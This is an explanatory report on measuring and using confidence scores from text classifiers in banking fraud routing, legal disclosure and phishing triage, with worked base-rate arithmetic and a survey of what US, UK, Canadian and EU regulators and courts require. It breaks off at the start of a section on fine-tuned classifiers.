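# Measuring and Using Uncertainty in High-Stakes Text Decisions in Finance, Law and Security

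## What text classifiers decide, and why accuracy is not enough

A text classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program that reads a piece of text and gives it a label from a fixed list. Banks use classifiers to route customers' messages, law firms use them to find documents they must hand over to the opposing side, and security teams use them to sort suspicious emails. Organisations increasingly do this with a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose program trained on huge amounts of text, and define the labels in written instructions.

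Most classifiers work in two steps, as Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*. A model computes a probability for each label, and a decision rule then picks one label, usually the most probable. The probability of the chosen label can serve as a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the label is to be right. An organisation that keeps only the label can still count how often its classifier is right, but it cannot tell which labels to doubt. In some of this work, one wrong label can cost a person their savings.

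### Who pays for a wrong label

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM agent that NatWest, a British bank, built for customers who report a problem payment. The agent asks a few questions, then classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive so that it reaches the right specialist team. On about 3,000 cases rebuilt from old call transcripts, the best model improved classification accuracy by 30.6% relative to the bank's old telephone menu. A companion program identifies customers who need a person instead. Over 90% of its hand-offs were correct, and it caught over 90% of the cases that needed one. The paper does not report whether the agent's confidence matched how often it was right. Other banks also use classifiers for routine requests. In the app that *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes, a classifier labels "pay people I owe"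 as a payment request and passes it to the program that transfers money.

When such a system misses a fraud report, the customer is the first to lose money, and the loss can grow within minutes. In a theft described in the BBC's *'I lost £165k to fraud in an hour'*, a customer of the e-money firm Revolut wrote in the app's chat that he had been scammed and asked for a freeze on his account. The message took 23 minutes to reach the team that could freeze it, and in that time the thieves took another £67,000. A misrouted message would do the same damage, although the BBC does not blame a classifier for this delay. Automated chat can also miss a complaint entirely. According to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, some systems may recognise a dispute only when the customer uses particular words. The CFPB also lists the risk that the technology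 misses a customer's attempt to invoke a legal right. Timing matters in law as well, because US federal regulations, published in the eCFR, cap a customer's loss at $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing. The opposite mistake, labelling an ordinary question as fraud, wastes a specialist's time and perhaps leaves a customer at a shop till with a frozen card.

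Law firms face the problem at a larger scale. In English civil litigation, each side must disclose the documents that help its case and those that damage it, so that both can prepare for trial with the same information (Hill Dickinson, *Get it right*). When the Gambling Commission defended its award of the national lottery licence, it collected more than 3 million documents, had 67 reviewers work through 330,000 of them, and disclosed 53,000 (Hill Dickinson, *It's a lottery!*). Predictive coding reduces the reading by having lawyers label a sample as relevant or irrelevant, then using software that learns from their choices to score the rest (FTI Consulting, *Using AI disclosure roundtable discussion*). LLMs have begun to judge relevance too. LinkedIn used one, with human quality control, in a Californian case (Whittaker, *AI assisted disclosure*).

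If the software leaves out a relevant document, the opponent may never learn that it exists. HSF Kramer's *Manual disclosure review ordered due to concerns over party's computer assisted review* (2018) reports that in *Triumph Controls v Primus* the High Court doubted the claimants' computer-assisted review and ordered them to read by hand a substantial number of the documents they had excluded. In a prosecution, the defendant suffers the consequences of this error. The Law Gazette has described how prosecutors at the UK's Serious Fraud Office at first missed vast volumes of relevant documents because of how its search software handled punctuation. The office reviewed 66 past convictions in cases that had used the same software and, with three still to check, had found nothing to cast doubt on them. The software was running a keyword search, but a classifier that missed the same documents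 would have put the same people at risk.

Releasing too much hurts the client. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Loss of legal privilege* recounts how the Gambling Commission mistakenly handed over more than 4,000 privileged documents (confidential legal communications that a party may withhold), and how the court let the opponent use some of them. Human reviewers made these errors, and not only on hard documents. The judgment, *The New Lottery Company Limited & Anor v The Gambling Commission*, published by the National Archives, mentions a batch of about 80 documents that went out without redactions, although other versions had gone out properly redacted.

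A security team's classifier sorts the emails that employees report as suspicious. If it marks a phishing email as harmless, colleagues who received the same email stay exposed, and the employer and anyone whose data the attacker reaches bear the loss. If it marks a genuine invoice as phishing, a supplier waits for payment and an analyst wastes an afternoon. Attackers also read about defences and change their wording in response. Banks face the same problem with scammers, but law firms mostly don't.

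### Ten thousand messages a month

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 messages a month, and 200 of them report fraud. The other 9,800 concern balances, cards, forgotten passwords. The bank wants a classifier to label each message "fraud report" or "other". (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

A program that labels every message "other" is right 9,800 times out of 10,000, which is 98% accuracy, but it misses all 200 fraud reports.

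A classifier that catches 90% of the fraud reports and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages would catch 180 reports, miss 20, and raise 98 false alarms. That is 118 errors in 10,000 messages, so its accuracy is 98.8%, less than one percentage point above the program that does nothing. Only 180 of its 278 flags are right, or 65%, though most people who hear "98.8% accurate" would expect nearly all of them to be.

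The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases that belong to the class of interest, here 2%. One per cent of a very large group is still a lot of messages next to 90% of a small one. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the rates alone:

share of flags that are right = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.0278 ≈ 0.65

If the bank keeps this classifier exactly as it is and only the number of fraud reports changes, the results move a long way:

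| Fraud reports in 10,000 messages | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% | 98.1% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 94.5% |

Accuracy falls as a larger share of the flags are right. The bottom row matters in practice because developers often build a test set that is half fraud reports, so that they have enough of them to count. On such a set, 99% of this classifier's flags are right, but in the bank's real inbox 65% are, even though the program works as before and customers write the same way.

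### The terms, with an example of each

Suppose next that the classifier attaches a confidence score to every answer, and that its 10,000 answers fall into four groups (invented again, but they add up to the same 118 errors):

| Answer | Confidence | Messages | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fraud report" | 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| "Fraud report" | 51% | 178 | 90 | 88 |
| "Other" | 88% | 122 | 107 | 15 |
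| "Other" | 99.9% | 9,600 | 9,595 | 5 |

The bank accepts answers with a confidence of 90% or more and has a person read the remaining 300 messages.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | A program that gives a text a label from a fixed list | "Someone has used my card" gets the label "fraud report" |
| Confidence score | The number a classifier attaches to its answer, meant to express how likely the answer is to be right | "Fraud report", 90% |
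| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency | Of 100 answers with 90% confidence, 90 are right |
| Error ranking | How well confidence puts right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves | Flags in the higher group are right more often than flags in the lower group, and would be even if the scores read 60% and 55% |
| Base rate | The share of all cases that belong to the class of interest | 200 fraud reports in 10,000 messages, or 2% |
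| Abstention | The system gives no answer on a case | The system leaves a message unlabelled |
| Deferral | Abstention that sends the case to a named alternative, usually a human reviewer | The fraud desk reads the 300 messages below 90% |
| Coverage | The share of cases that are auto-decided, meaning that the system's answer stands without human review | 9,700 of 10,000, or 97% |
| Selective risk | The error rate among auto-decided cases | 15 errors in 9,700, or 0.15% |

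Coverage and selective risk follow the definitions in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk but never leaves people with less to read. According to *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), operators typically fix an error budget, such as 5%, and look for the highest coverage that stays within it. Error-detection AUROC is a common measure of how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one and 0.5 when the scores are no better than chance (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026).

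The 300 deferred messages are 3% of the traffic and include 103 of the 118 errors. If the fraud desk reads them all correctly, the number of missed fraud reports falls from 20 to 5. The bank could not have identified these 300 messages from the 98.8% accuracy figure alone.

### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If the classifier instead missed 60 fraud reports and raised 58 false alarms, it would still make 118 mistakes and be 98.8% accurate, but three times as many defrauded customers would wait in the wrong queue. A bank that would rather handle a hundred false alarms than miss one theft can't see this difference from accuracy alone.

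Even a very accurate review can make a damaging error. In *Atlantisrealm v Intelligent Land Investments*, the reviewers let through one privileged document out of 7,389, according to Chambers (2017), and the dispute over it reached the Court of Appeal. Few classifiers will have a lower error rate. The firm even had a deferral rule of a kind. Junior reviewers did the first pass, and a senior lawyer saw only the documents they had marked "unclear", as Simmons & Simmons' *Mistaken disclosure* explains. The privileged document never reached the senior lawyer. Deferring uncertain cases can catch an error only when the first reviewer, whether a person or a classifier, is unsure about that document.

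People who design such rules therefore have to account for the reviewers as well as the classifier. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) includes both the cost of a review and the human expert's error rate, and argues that earlier methods left these out of their cost structures.

Replacing accuracy with another average doesn't solve the problem. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested LLMs as content moderators, a task similar to sorting reported emails because both involve finding rare harmful items among harmless ones. Of the models it ranked, the small open model OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall calibration error (0.127, where 0 is perfect) but missed the most harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged too much, and its calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on benign ones.

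Averages over customers can mislead in the same way. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) applied a single confidence threshold to many languages, aiming for the set of labels the system still considered possible to include the right one 90% of the time. Well-resourced languages exceeded this target, while harder ones fell short. Setting a separate threshold for each language met the target in all of them, but some languages then needed far more human review than others. A bank's customers who write in a less common language could therefore get worse service than the overall figure suggests.

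A classifier's accuracy on one collection of texts may not carry over to the texts it handles in use. The table of base rates shows how much can change even when the texts look the same, and new kinds of text are harder still. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (Hu and Khan, 2021) gives the example of a classifier trained only on restaurant reviews that labels the sentence "Deep learning is data hungry" a positive review with a probability of 0.99. The sentence is not a review, but the classifier has no label for that. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) also found this weakness in financial text. It studied programs that pick out names, such as those of companies, and found that simple probability scores were hard to beat on the kind of text the programs had trained on but lost that advantage on other kinds. So a confidence score can fail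 when a bank most needs it, as when a new scam brings in messages unlike any in the test set.

### Deciding about one customer

A monthly accuracy figure is good enough for some purposes, such as deciding how many staff a fraud desk needs, because those decisions depend on totals. But someone at the desk deciding whether to freeze an account over a single message needs to know how likely the classifier is to be wrong about that message.

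The 98.8% figure is misleading for that decision because it mostly reflects thousands of easy messages about other things. The 65% figure is more useful because it covers only flagged messages. With the confidence scores from the example, the clerk can also tell whether this flag belongs to a group in which 90% are right or one in which about half are. The clerk could reasonably freeze the account at once for a flag from the first group, and phone the customer before freezing it for a flag from the second. A bank that treats all 278 flags alike will either freeze the accounts of 98 customers who reported no fraud or make 180 defrauded customers wait for a call.

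This reasoning requires calibrated scores. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which deals with predicting court judgments, points out that a 90% cut-off is only meaningful if answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Scores taken directly from an LLM often fail this test. *Know When You're Wrong* found that confidence scores from several model families separated right answers from wrong ones well but were far from the models' actual accuracy. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may be part of the cause, since *BaseCal* (2026) found that raw models were better calibrated than their finished versions.

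*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) goes further and argues that only calibration supports deferral, because good error ranking only puts cases in order. That seems too strong. A bank with enough labelled messages can sort them by score, count the errors above each possible threshold and choose one that keeps selective risk below its limit, even if the scores are badly overconfident. But it can't treat such a score on a single message as a probability and weigh it against what a mistake would cost that customer.

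Calibration is no use without error ranking either. If the classifier in the example gave every answer a confidence of 98.8%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the clerk could not tell which messages were more likely to be misclassified. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model is right half the time and its score is always 50%, and notes that standard calibration error rates this uninformative score as perfect. Calibration error also ignores the stakes, so it is the same whether the task is trading shares or summarising papers for a course project. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) concludes that low calibration error does not show that a system is safe for high-stakes use.

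A confidence score describes a group of messages, even when it is well calibrated and ranks errors well. Baan and colleagues caution that good calibration on a dataset might not justify trust in any single future prediction. A clerk who freezes accounts at 90% confidence will be wrong about one customer in ten, and the score doesn't show which one, so the bank also needs a quick way for that customer to get the account back.

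## What regulators, courts and standards ask for

In the laws, rules and guidance covered in this section, lawmakers and supervisors want somebody to measure how often a system is right, write down where it fails, and be able to overrule it. None of these documents requires a classifier to produce calibrated confidence scores, to abstain when it is unsure, or to reach a minimum accuracy. A bank could satisfy almost all of them with a classifier that returns only a label. Some of the demands carry heavy fines, while others are advice that no supervisor will punish a bank for ignoring.

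### Model risk guidance for US banks

From 2011, the main American guidance was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on "model risk", roughly the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced it on 17 April 2026. They expect the new guidance, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the guidance to national banks, adds that a smaller bank may need it too if it uses unusually many models or unusually complex ones.

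The part that deals most directly with accuracy is "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. For the fraud-message classifier in the worked example, the bank would check how many flagged messages really reported fraud. It would also have to search the messages labelled "other" for fraud reports the classifier missed. The agencies propose no error limits, but they suggest adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model if errors exceed the limits the bank has set. In banking, "recalibrating" means re-estimating a model's parameters, which is broader than correcting its confidence scores.

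The 2026 guidance covers uncertainty in less detail than the older SR 11-7. SR 11-7 advised banks to account for the uncertainty in their models, and mentioned confidence intervals and ranges of outputs as ways to show it. The 2026 text mentions uncertainty only in a warning that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds to it. The agencies still want users to understand a model's limitations. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, they advise telling the people concerned about those limitations and restricting the model's use or watching it more closely.

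The guidance describes human review as "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine the model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They review the model as a whole, so a bank could follow the guidance fully without anyone reading any of the messages for which the model's output is uncertain.

The guidance isn't enforceable. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although a footnote allows for action if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as binding.

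The agencies also left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own), which they describe as new and fast-changing. They don't define "generative", which matters for text classification. The guidance covers a bank that trains a conventional classifier on its own labelled messages, but probably not one that gives an LLM written instructions for the same job. The agencies still expect the second bank to decide for itself what controls the LLM needs.

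In April the OCC promised that the agencies would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. The request was still a plan on 12 June, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The FDIC has since made a separate request for comments on how it examines banks' IT, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

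Many banks will buy a classifier from a vendor, who may refuse to reveal its code or training data. Under the April guidance, which also covers purchased models, the bank should learn what it can about the model's design and development data and keep checking its results against outcomes. The agencies have also proposed new guidance on vendors in general, with comments due by 16 November 2026. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the new guidance would also be unenforceable, and that banks could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical.

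### The OCC's framework for generative AI

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's current name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that the framework covers the generative and agentic systems missing from the April guidance but creates no new legal requirements. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

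Its examples fall into four tiers, according to how much harm a wrong action could do, whether the bank could reverse it, and how far the system acts alone. Releasing a hold on a suspected fraud is in the top tier, and deciding what to do with a money-laundering alert is in the second. Decision support belongs in the third if a person must approve every output, the data are not very sensitive, and the bank can undo the result.

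A deferral threshold can therefore put one classifier in two tiers. Suppose a bank uses an LLM to judge whether a held payment is fraudulent, releases the payment automatically when the model is confident that it is genuine, and sends the rest to staff. The automatic releases look like the OCC's top-tier example, while the deferred cases look much more like supported human decisions. If the bank lowers the threshold to save staff time, it moves payments from staff review to automatic release, and an examiner could reasonably ask what evidence justified the change. A risk-coverage curve, which shows how selective risk changes as the threshold moves, would provide direct evidence, although the framework does not require one.

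OCC examiners are also supposed to check whether human review provides real oversight. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to reject or halt an action, and a person who approves very large numbers of outputs may not provide much oversight. The article also recommends that banks document when a system "must abstain or escalate". This is only one of the article's practical suggestions, but it is the closest thing to a demand for abstention in American bank supervision.

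These systems are harder to test than older models. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports the OCC's view that conventional validation may be insufficient when a system gives varying outputs, changes often or depends on another company's model. Confidence scores have the same problem. If a bank finds in March that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, they may no longer be in June if the vendor has updated the model.

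The framework may have more force where a wrong output breaks an existing law. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes the OCC's reminder that AI "does not change the bank’s underlying legal obligations". It also says that after a failure a bank may need to find everyone affected, assess the harm to each, and have someone independent verify that the repairs are complete. A bank that stores only the final label for each message would struggle to find everyone affected.

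Under standards in force since 2 November 2026, OCC and FDIC examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention" (a formal demand that a bank fix a problem) only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. Crowell & Moring point out that departing from the framework is not enough. Poor calibration in a fraud classifier would rarely meet that test by itself, but if the classifier sent card disputes to the wrong queue and the bank then missed a legal deadline, examiners could cite that violation.

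In June CNA reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. By October the agencies were asking whether people remained involved in key decisions and whether banks could audit their AI agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. A bank that has measured selective risk and kept its logs will find such questions easier to answer, whatever the legal status of the guidance behind them.

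### Britain and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its expectations for models in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes those that output categories rather than numbers, and it makes no exception for generative AI. An LLM that labels customer messages could therefore count as a model under SS1/23 but fall outside the US model guidance.

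The PRA expects firms to validate models independently, monitor their performance and record their limitations. Where a model doesn't adequately reflect some risk or uncertainty, a firm may adjust its output but must justify the adjustment. The PRA wrote this with capital and loan-loss models in mind, and it fits a message classifier awkwardly because there is no obvious way to add a margin to the label "fraud report", as a firm can with a loss estimate. The closest equivalent would be to have people review more of the doubtful messages.

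Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, OSFI, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. OSFI wants institutions to rate each model's risk, considering factors such as its autonomy and its effect on customers, and to validate and monitor higher-risk models more rigorously.

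Both texts set out supervisory expectations, so a firm that ignores one does not automatically break the law. But unlike the American agencies, the PRA and OSFI haven't promised to refrain from criticizing firms that ignore their guidance, which in practice makes it considerably stronger than the US guidance. Neither supervisor gives a figure for acceptable accuracy or requires calibrated confidence.

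### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, a company that breaches the duties below can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most duties fall on the "provider", who develops the system or markets it under its own name, and fewer on the "deployer", who uses it. Under Article 25, a bank that gives a general-purpose LLM a new high-risk purpose, such as scoring loan applicants, can become a provider even if it did not train the model.

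Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life. The Act does not specify that level, but providers must declare it in the instructions for use, along with the metrics they used. Article 13 adds that the instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could change the declared accuracy. A change in the base rate is foreseeable, so a provider who declares 98.8% accuracy without describing the mix of cases used to measure it would be giving deployers poor and arguably unlawful information.

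Article 13 also requires, where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing calibration. If a system displays "90%" beside a label, a deployer can't interpret the number without knowing how often answers with that score are right. A provider could avoid this problem by showing no score, which the Act doesn't clearly forbid.

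Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires robustness, which includes resistance to inputs designed to fool the system. People who filter phishing emails know this problem well, but the Act will seldom apply to their filters, as its list of high-risk uses shows.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to read every case. Only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features does the Act require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it,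 with some exceptions.

High-risk uses of text classifiers mostly come from a list in Annex III:

| Field | Uses on the list | Similar uses that are not |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Assessing a person's creditworthiness; assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Detecting financial fraud, which the Act expressly excepts from the creditworthiness entry; routing customers' messages |
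| Justice | Helping a judge, or an arbitrator in a similar role, to research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case | A law firm's search for documents to disclose; a court's purely administrative work |
| Policing | Assessing the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk that someone will offend, where the law allows it; profiling people during an investigation | A company's own filter for suspicious emails |

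Some systems on the list are exempt from the high-risk duties because they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, but a system that profiles people is never exempt.

So sorting bank messages, finding documents for disclosure and filtering reported emails are generally not high-risk under the Act. The fraud exception is the most surprising of these omissions, because a wrong fraud label can lead a bank to freeze someone's money, just as a bad credit score can lead it to refuse them a loan. Lawmakers wanted to leave room for fraud detection that EU law provides for. A bank that relies on the exception must still comply with data protection law.

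The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Articles 13 to 15 don't yet apply, but a system designed now may well be in use when they do.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to personal data, whether or not the AI Act classes a use as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and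 contest the decision. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected scoring companies' argument that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to them because they only supply a number and somebody else makes the decision. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it gave her a general outline and withheld the details as a trade secret.

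The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that Article 22 would otherwise leave a gap, because the lender, who makes the final decision, may not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency would owe the applicant nothing under the article. The court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score, but it noted the referring court's finding that an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost every case.

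A bank might buy a score from a vendor that estimates the probability that a customer is committing fraud. If the bank closes accounts whenever the probability passes 90%, and a clerk confirms every closure, it may well be drawing strongly on the score. European data protection authorities advise that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. How often reviewers change it is therefore relevant evidence. A rate near zero is ambiguous, though, since it could mean that reviewers approve every closure without scrutiny or that the score is excellent. The bank could find out which by having reviewers judge a sample of cases without seeing the score.

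The GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate is hard to apply to probabilities. A score of "90% likely to be fraud" isn't false just because the customer turns out to be honest, but it is misleading if only half of the people with that score committed fraud, because the score is then poorly calibrated. Article 22 doesn't mention calibration, but a non-binding recital calls for companies to use appropriate statistical procedures and measures that minimise errors when they profile people. A deployer could cite a calibration test as evidence of both.

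### Error rates in US courts

In American federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert, and excludes testimony that doesn't meet Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Error rates come from *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) rather than from the text of the rule. In that case, the Supreme Court listed things a judge may consider, including whether others have tested and published the method, whether experts in the field accept it, and its "known or potential rate of error". The Court named no acceptable rate and described the list as flexible.

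*Daubert* does not specify which error rate to report, and a classifier has several. An expert could truthfully tell a court that the fraud-message classifier in the worked example has an error rate of about 1%. But if the case depends on whether one flagged message reported fraud, the far more relevant figure is the share of flags that are wrong, which is 35%.

Rule 702 covers AI tools when an expert relies on them. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming law review article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. He argues that the existing rules are mostly adequate but leave a gap when the witness is not an expert. His example is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no evidence rule squarely prevents.

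The proposed Rule 707 would have extended the conditions of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It would have exempted simple instruments such as thermometers. In May 2025, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed (National Law Review, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Meeting Agenda*, 2026).

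Many comments were hostile. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts now routinely admit. Others objected that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts, or that opponents would use the hearings to cause delay. Another complaint was that the rule was too narrow, since it would apply only if a party admitted that a machine had produced the evidence.

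On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee declined to send proposed Rule 707 forward, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*, and in June the committee above it returned the proposal for revision and further study. The advisory committee discussed the proposal again in Boston on 15 October, when it heard from panels of experts. They struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), whose account of the meeting mentions no vote. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving closer to shelving the project. Rule 707 is therefore not law, and deployers should not plan on it becoming law soon.

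The debate over Rule 707 can still help show what an opponent might ask for. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that a hearing under the rule would call for error rates, the composition of the training data and validation studies, which vendors of secret methods may refuse to supply. An expert who relies on the same tool today can face similar questions under Rule 702. A firm that may have to defend a classifier in court would do well to get this information before signing the contract.

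The article also says that a party offering the output of predictive coding as evidence usually has to show only that the output is relevant and authentic. In most disclosure exercises this requirement doesn't arise, because the lawyers use the labels to choose documents and submit only the documents to the court. Judges supervise the search through the rules on disclosure.

### Probability words in intelligence analysis

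Analysts in the US intelligence agencies have worked since 2015 under the current version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for their reports. The directive binds the agencies, whose own staff check reports against it, and gives outsiders no right to enforce it. A company's security team is free to ignore it. It is nevertheless the only instrument here that makes people state how uncertain they are about individual judgments, and it attaches numbers to the words:

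| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These numbers define what the terms mean, not how well analysts must perform. An analyst who writes "likely" must mean a probability between 55% and 80%, but the directive doesn't require anyone to check whether 55% to 80% of the judgments called likely proved true. It does call for accurate judgments, while acknowledging that accuracy is sometimes difficult to establish. Anyone who keeps the reports and learns the outcomes could do this check, which is a test of calibration.

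The directive separates the likelihood that something is true or will happen from confidence in the judgment, which reflects how good its basis is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put the two in the same sentence, so a report might read, "The group very likely sent these emails. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source."

In ICD 203's terms, a classifier's confidence score is a likelihood. An intelligence analyst could easily misread it, because "confidence: 90%" on a screen looks like a statement about the evidence. Suppose a classifier attributes two threat reports to the same group, each with a score of 85%. One report has twelve pages of technical detail and the other is a paragraph copied from a blog. If the scores are calibrated, both attributions could be "very likely" under ICD 203, but the analyst should have less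 confidence in the second and explain why. The score doesn't show this difference in evidence, so developers of tools for such analysts should label the number "estimated probability" and show the sources beside it.

### Evidence that would answer each demand

A deployer subject to several of these instruments can satisfy most of them with the same few tests and records. The figures in this table come from the worked example of 10,000 bank messages.

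| Demand | Where it comes from | Evidence a deployer could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs with real outcomes | Federal Reserve guidance, SS1/23, E-23 | Error counts from a random sample of real messages, including those labelled "other", with the sampling dates |
| Declare accuracy and how the provider measured it | AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy (98.8%), share of fraud reports caught (90%) and share of flags that are right (65%), with the base rate (2%) |
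| Help users interpret the output | AI Act, Article 13 | A table of confidence groups and observed results: of 100 flags at 90% confidence, 90 were right |
| Disclose limitations | Federal Reserve guidance, SS1/23, AI Act, Article 13 | Separate results for each language, customer group and type of text, and for messages newer than the training data |
| Monitor performance and act when it falls | Federal Reserve guidance, SS1/23, E-23 | Limits for selective risk and missed fraud reports that the bank fixed in advance, monthly results, and a note of what it did after each breach |
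| Withstand errors and manipulation | AI Act, Article 15 | Results on misspelt messages and on scams that testers reworded to avoid detection |
| Check models bought from vendors | Federal Reserve guidance | The bank's own test on its own messages, repeated after every vendor update |
| Give people real power to overrule | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; OCC framework | The deferral rule, time per case, reviewers' training records, how often they overrule the system, and their verdicts on a sample they judged without seeing the score |
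| Limit decisions made solely by machine | GDPR, Article 22; SCHUFA judgment | A list of auto-decided outcomes that seriously affect customers, the exception that permits each, and a log of requests for human intervention with response times |
| Show a known or potential error rate | *Daubert*, under Rule 702 | Rates for each type of error on texts like those in the case, with margins of error, and an expert who can explain the test |
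| State likelihood and the quality of the evidence separately | ICD 203 | A calibrated probability translated into the directive's terms, and a separate sentence on the sources |
| Find and compensate everyone affected by a failure | OCC framework | A log of each message with the model version, score, threshold, label and final decision |

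## Getting a confidence score from a text classifier

Much of the evidence in that table, such as results for each confidence group or a log of scores and thresholds, requires a classifier that gives a confidence score with every label. How the organisation gets that score depends on how it built the classifier. It can fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on labelled examples such as a bank's own messages, or prompt an LLM, which means giving it written instructions that list the labels. A fine-tuned classifier usually computes a probability for each label, but a prompted LLM returns a written answer, so the organisation must get the score another way.

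### Fine-tuned classifiers

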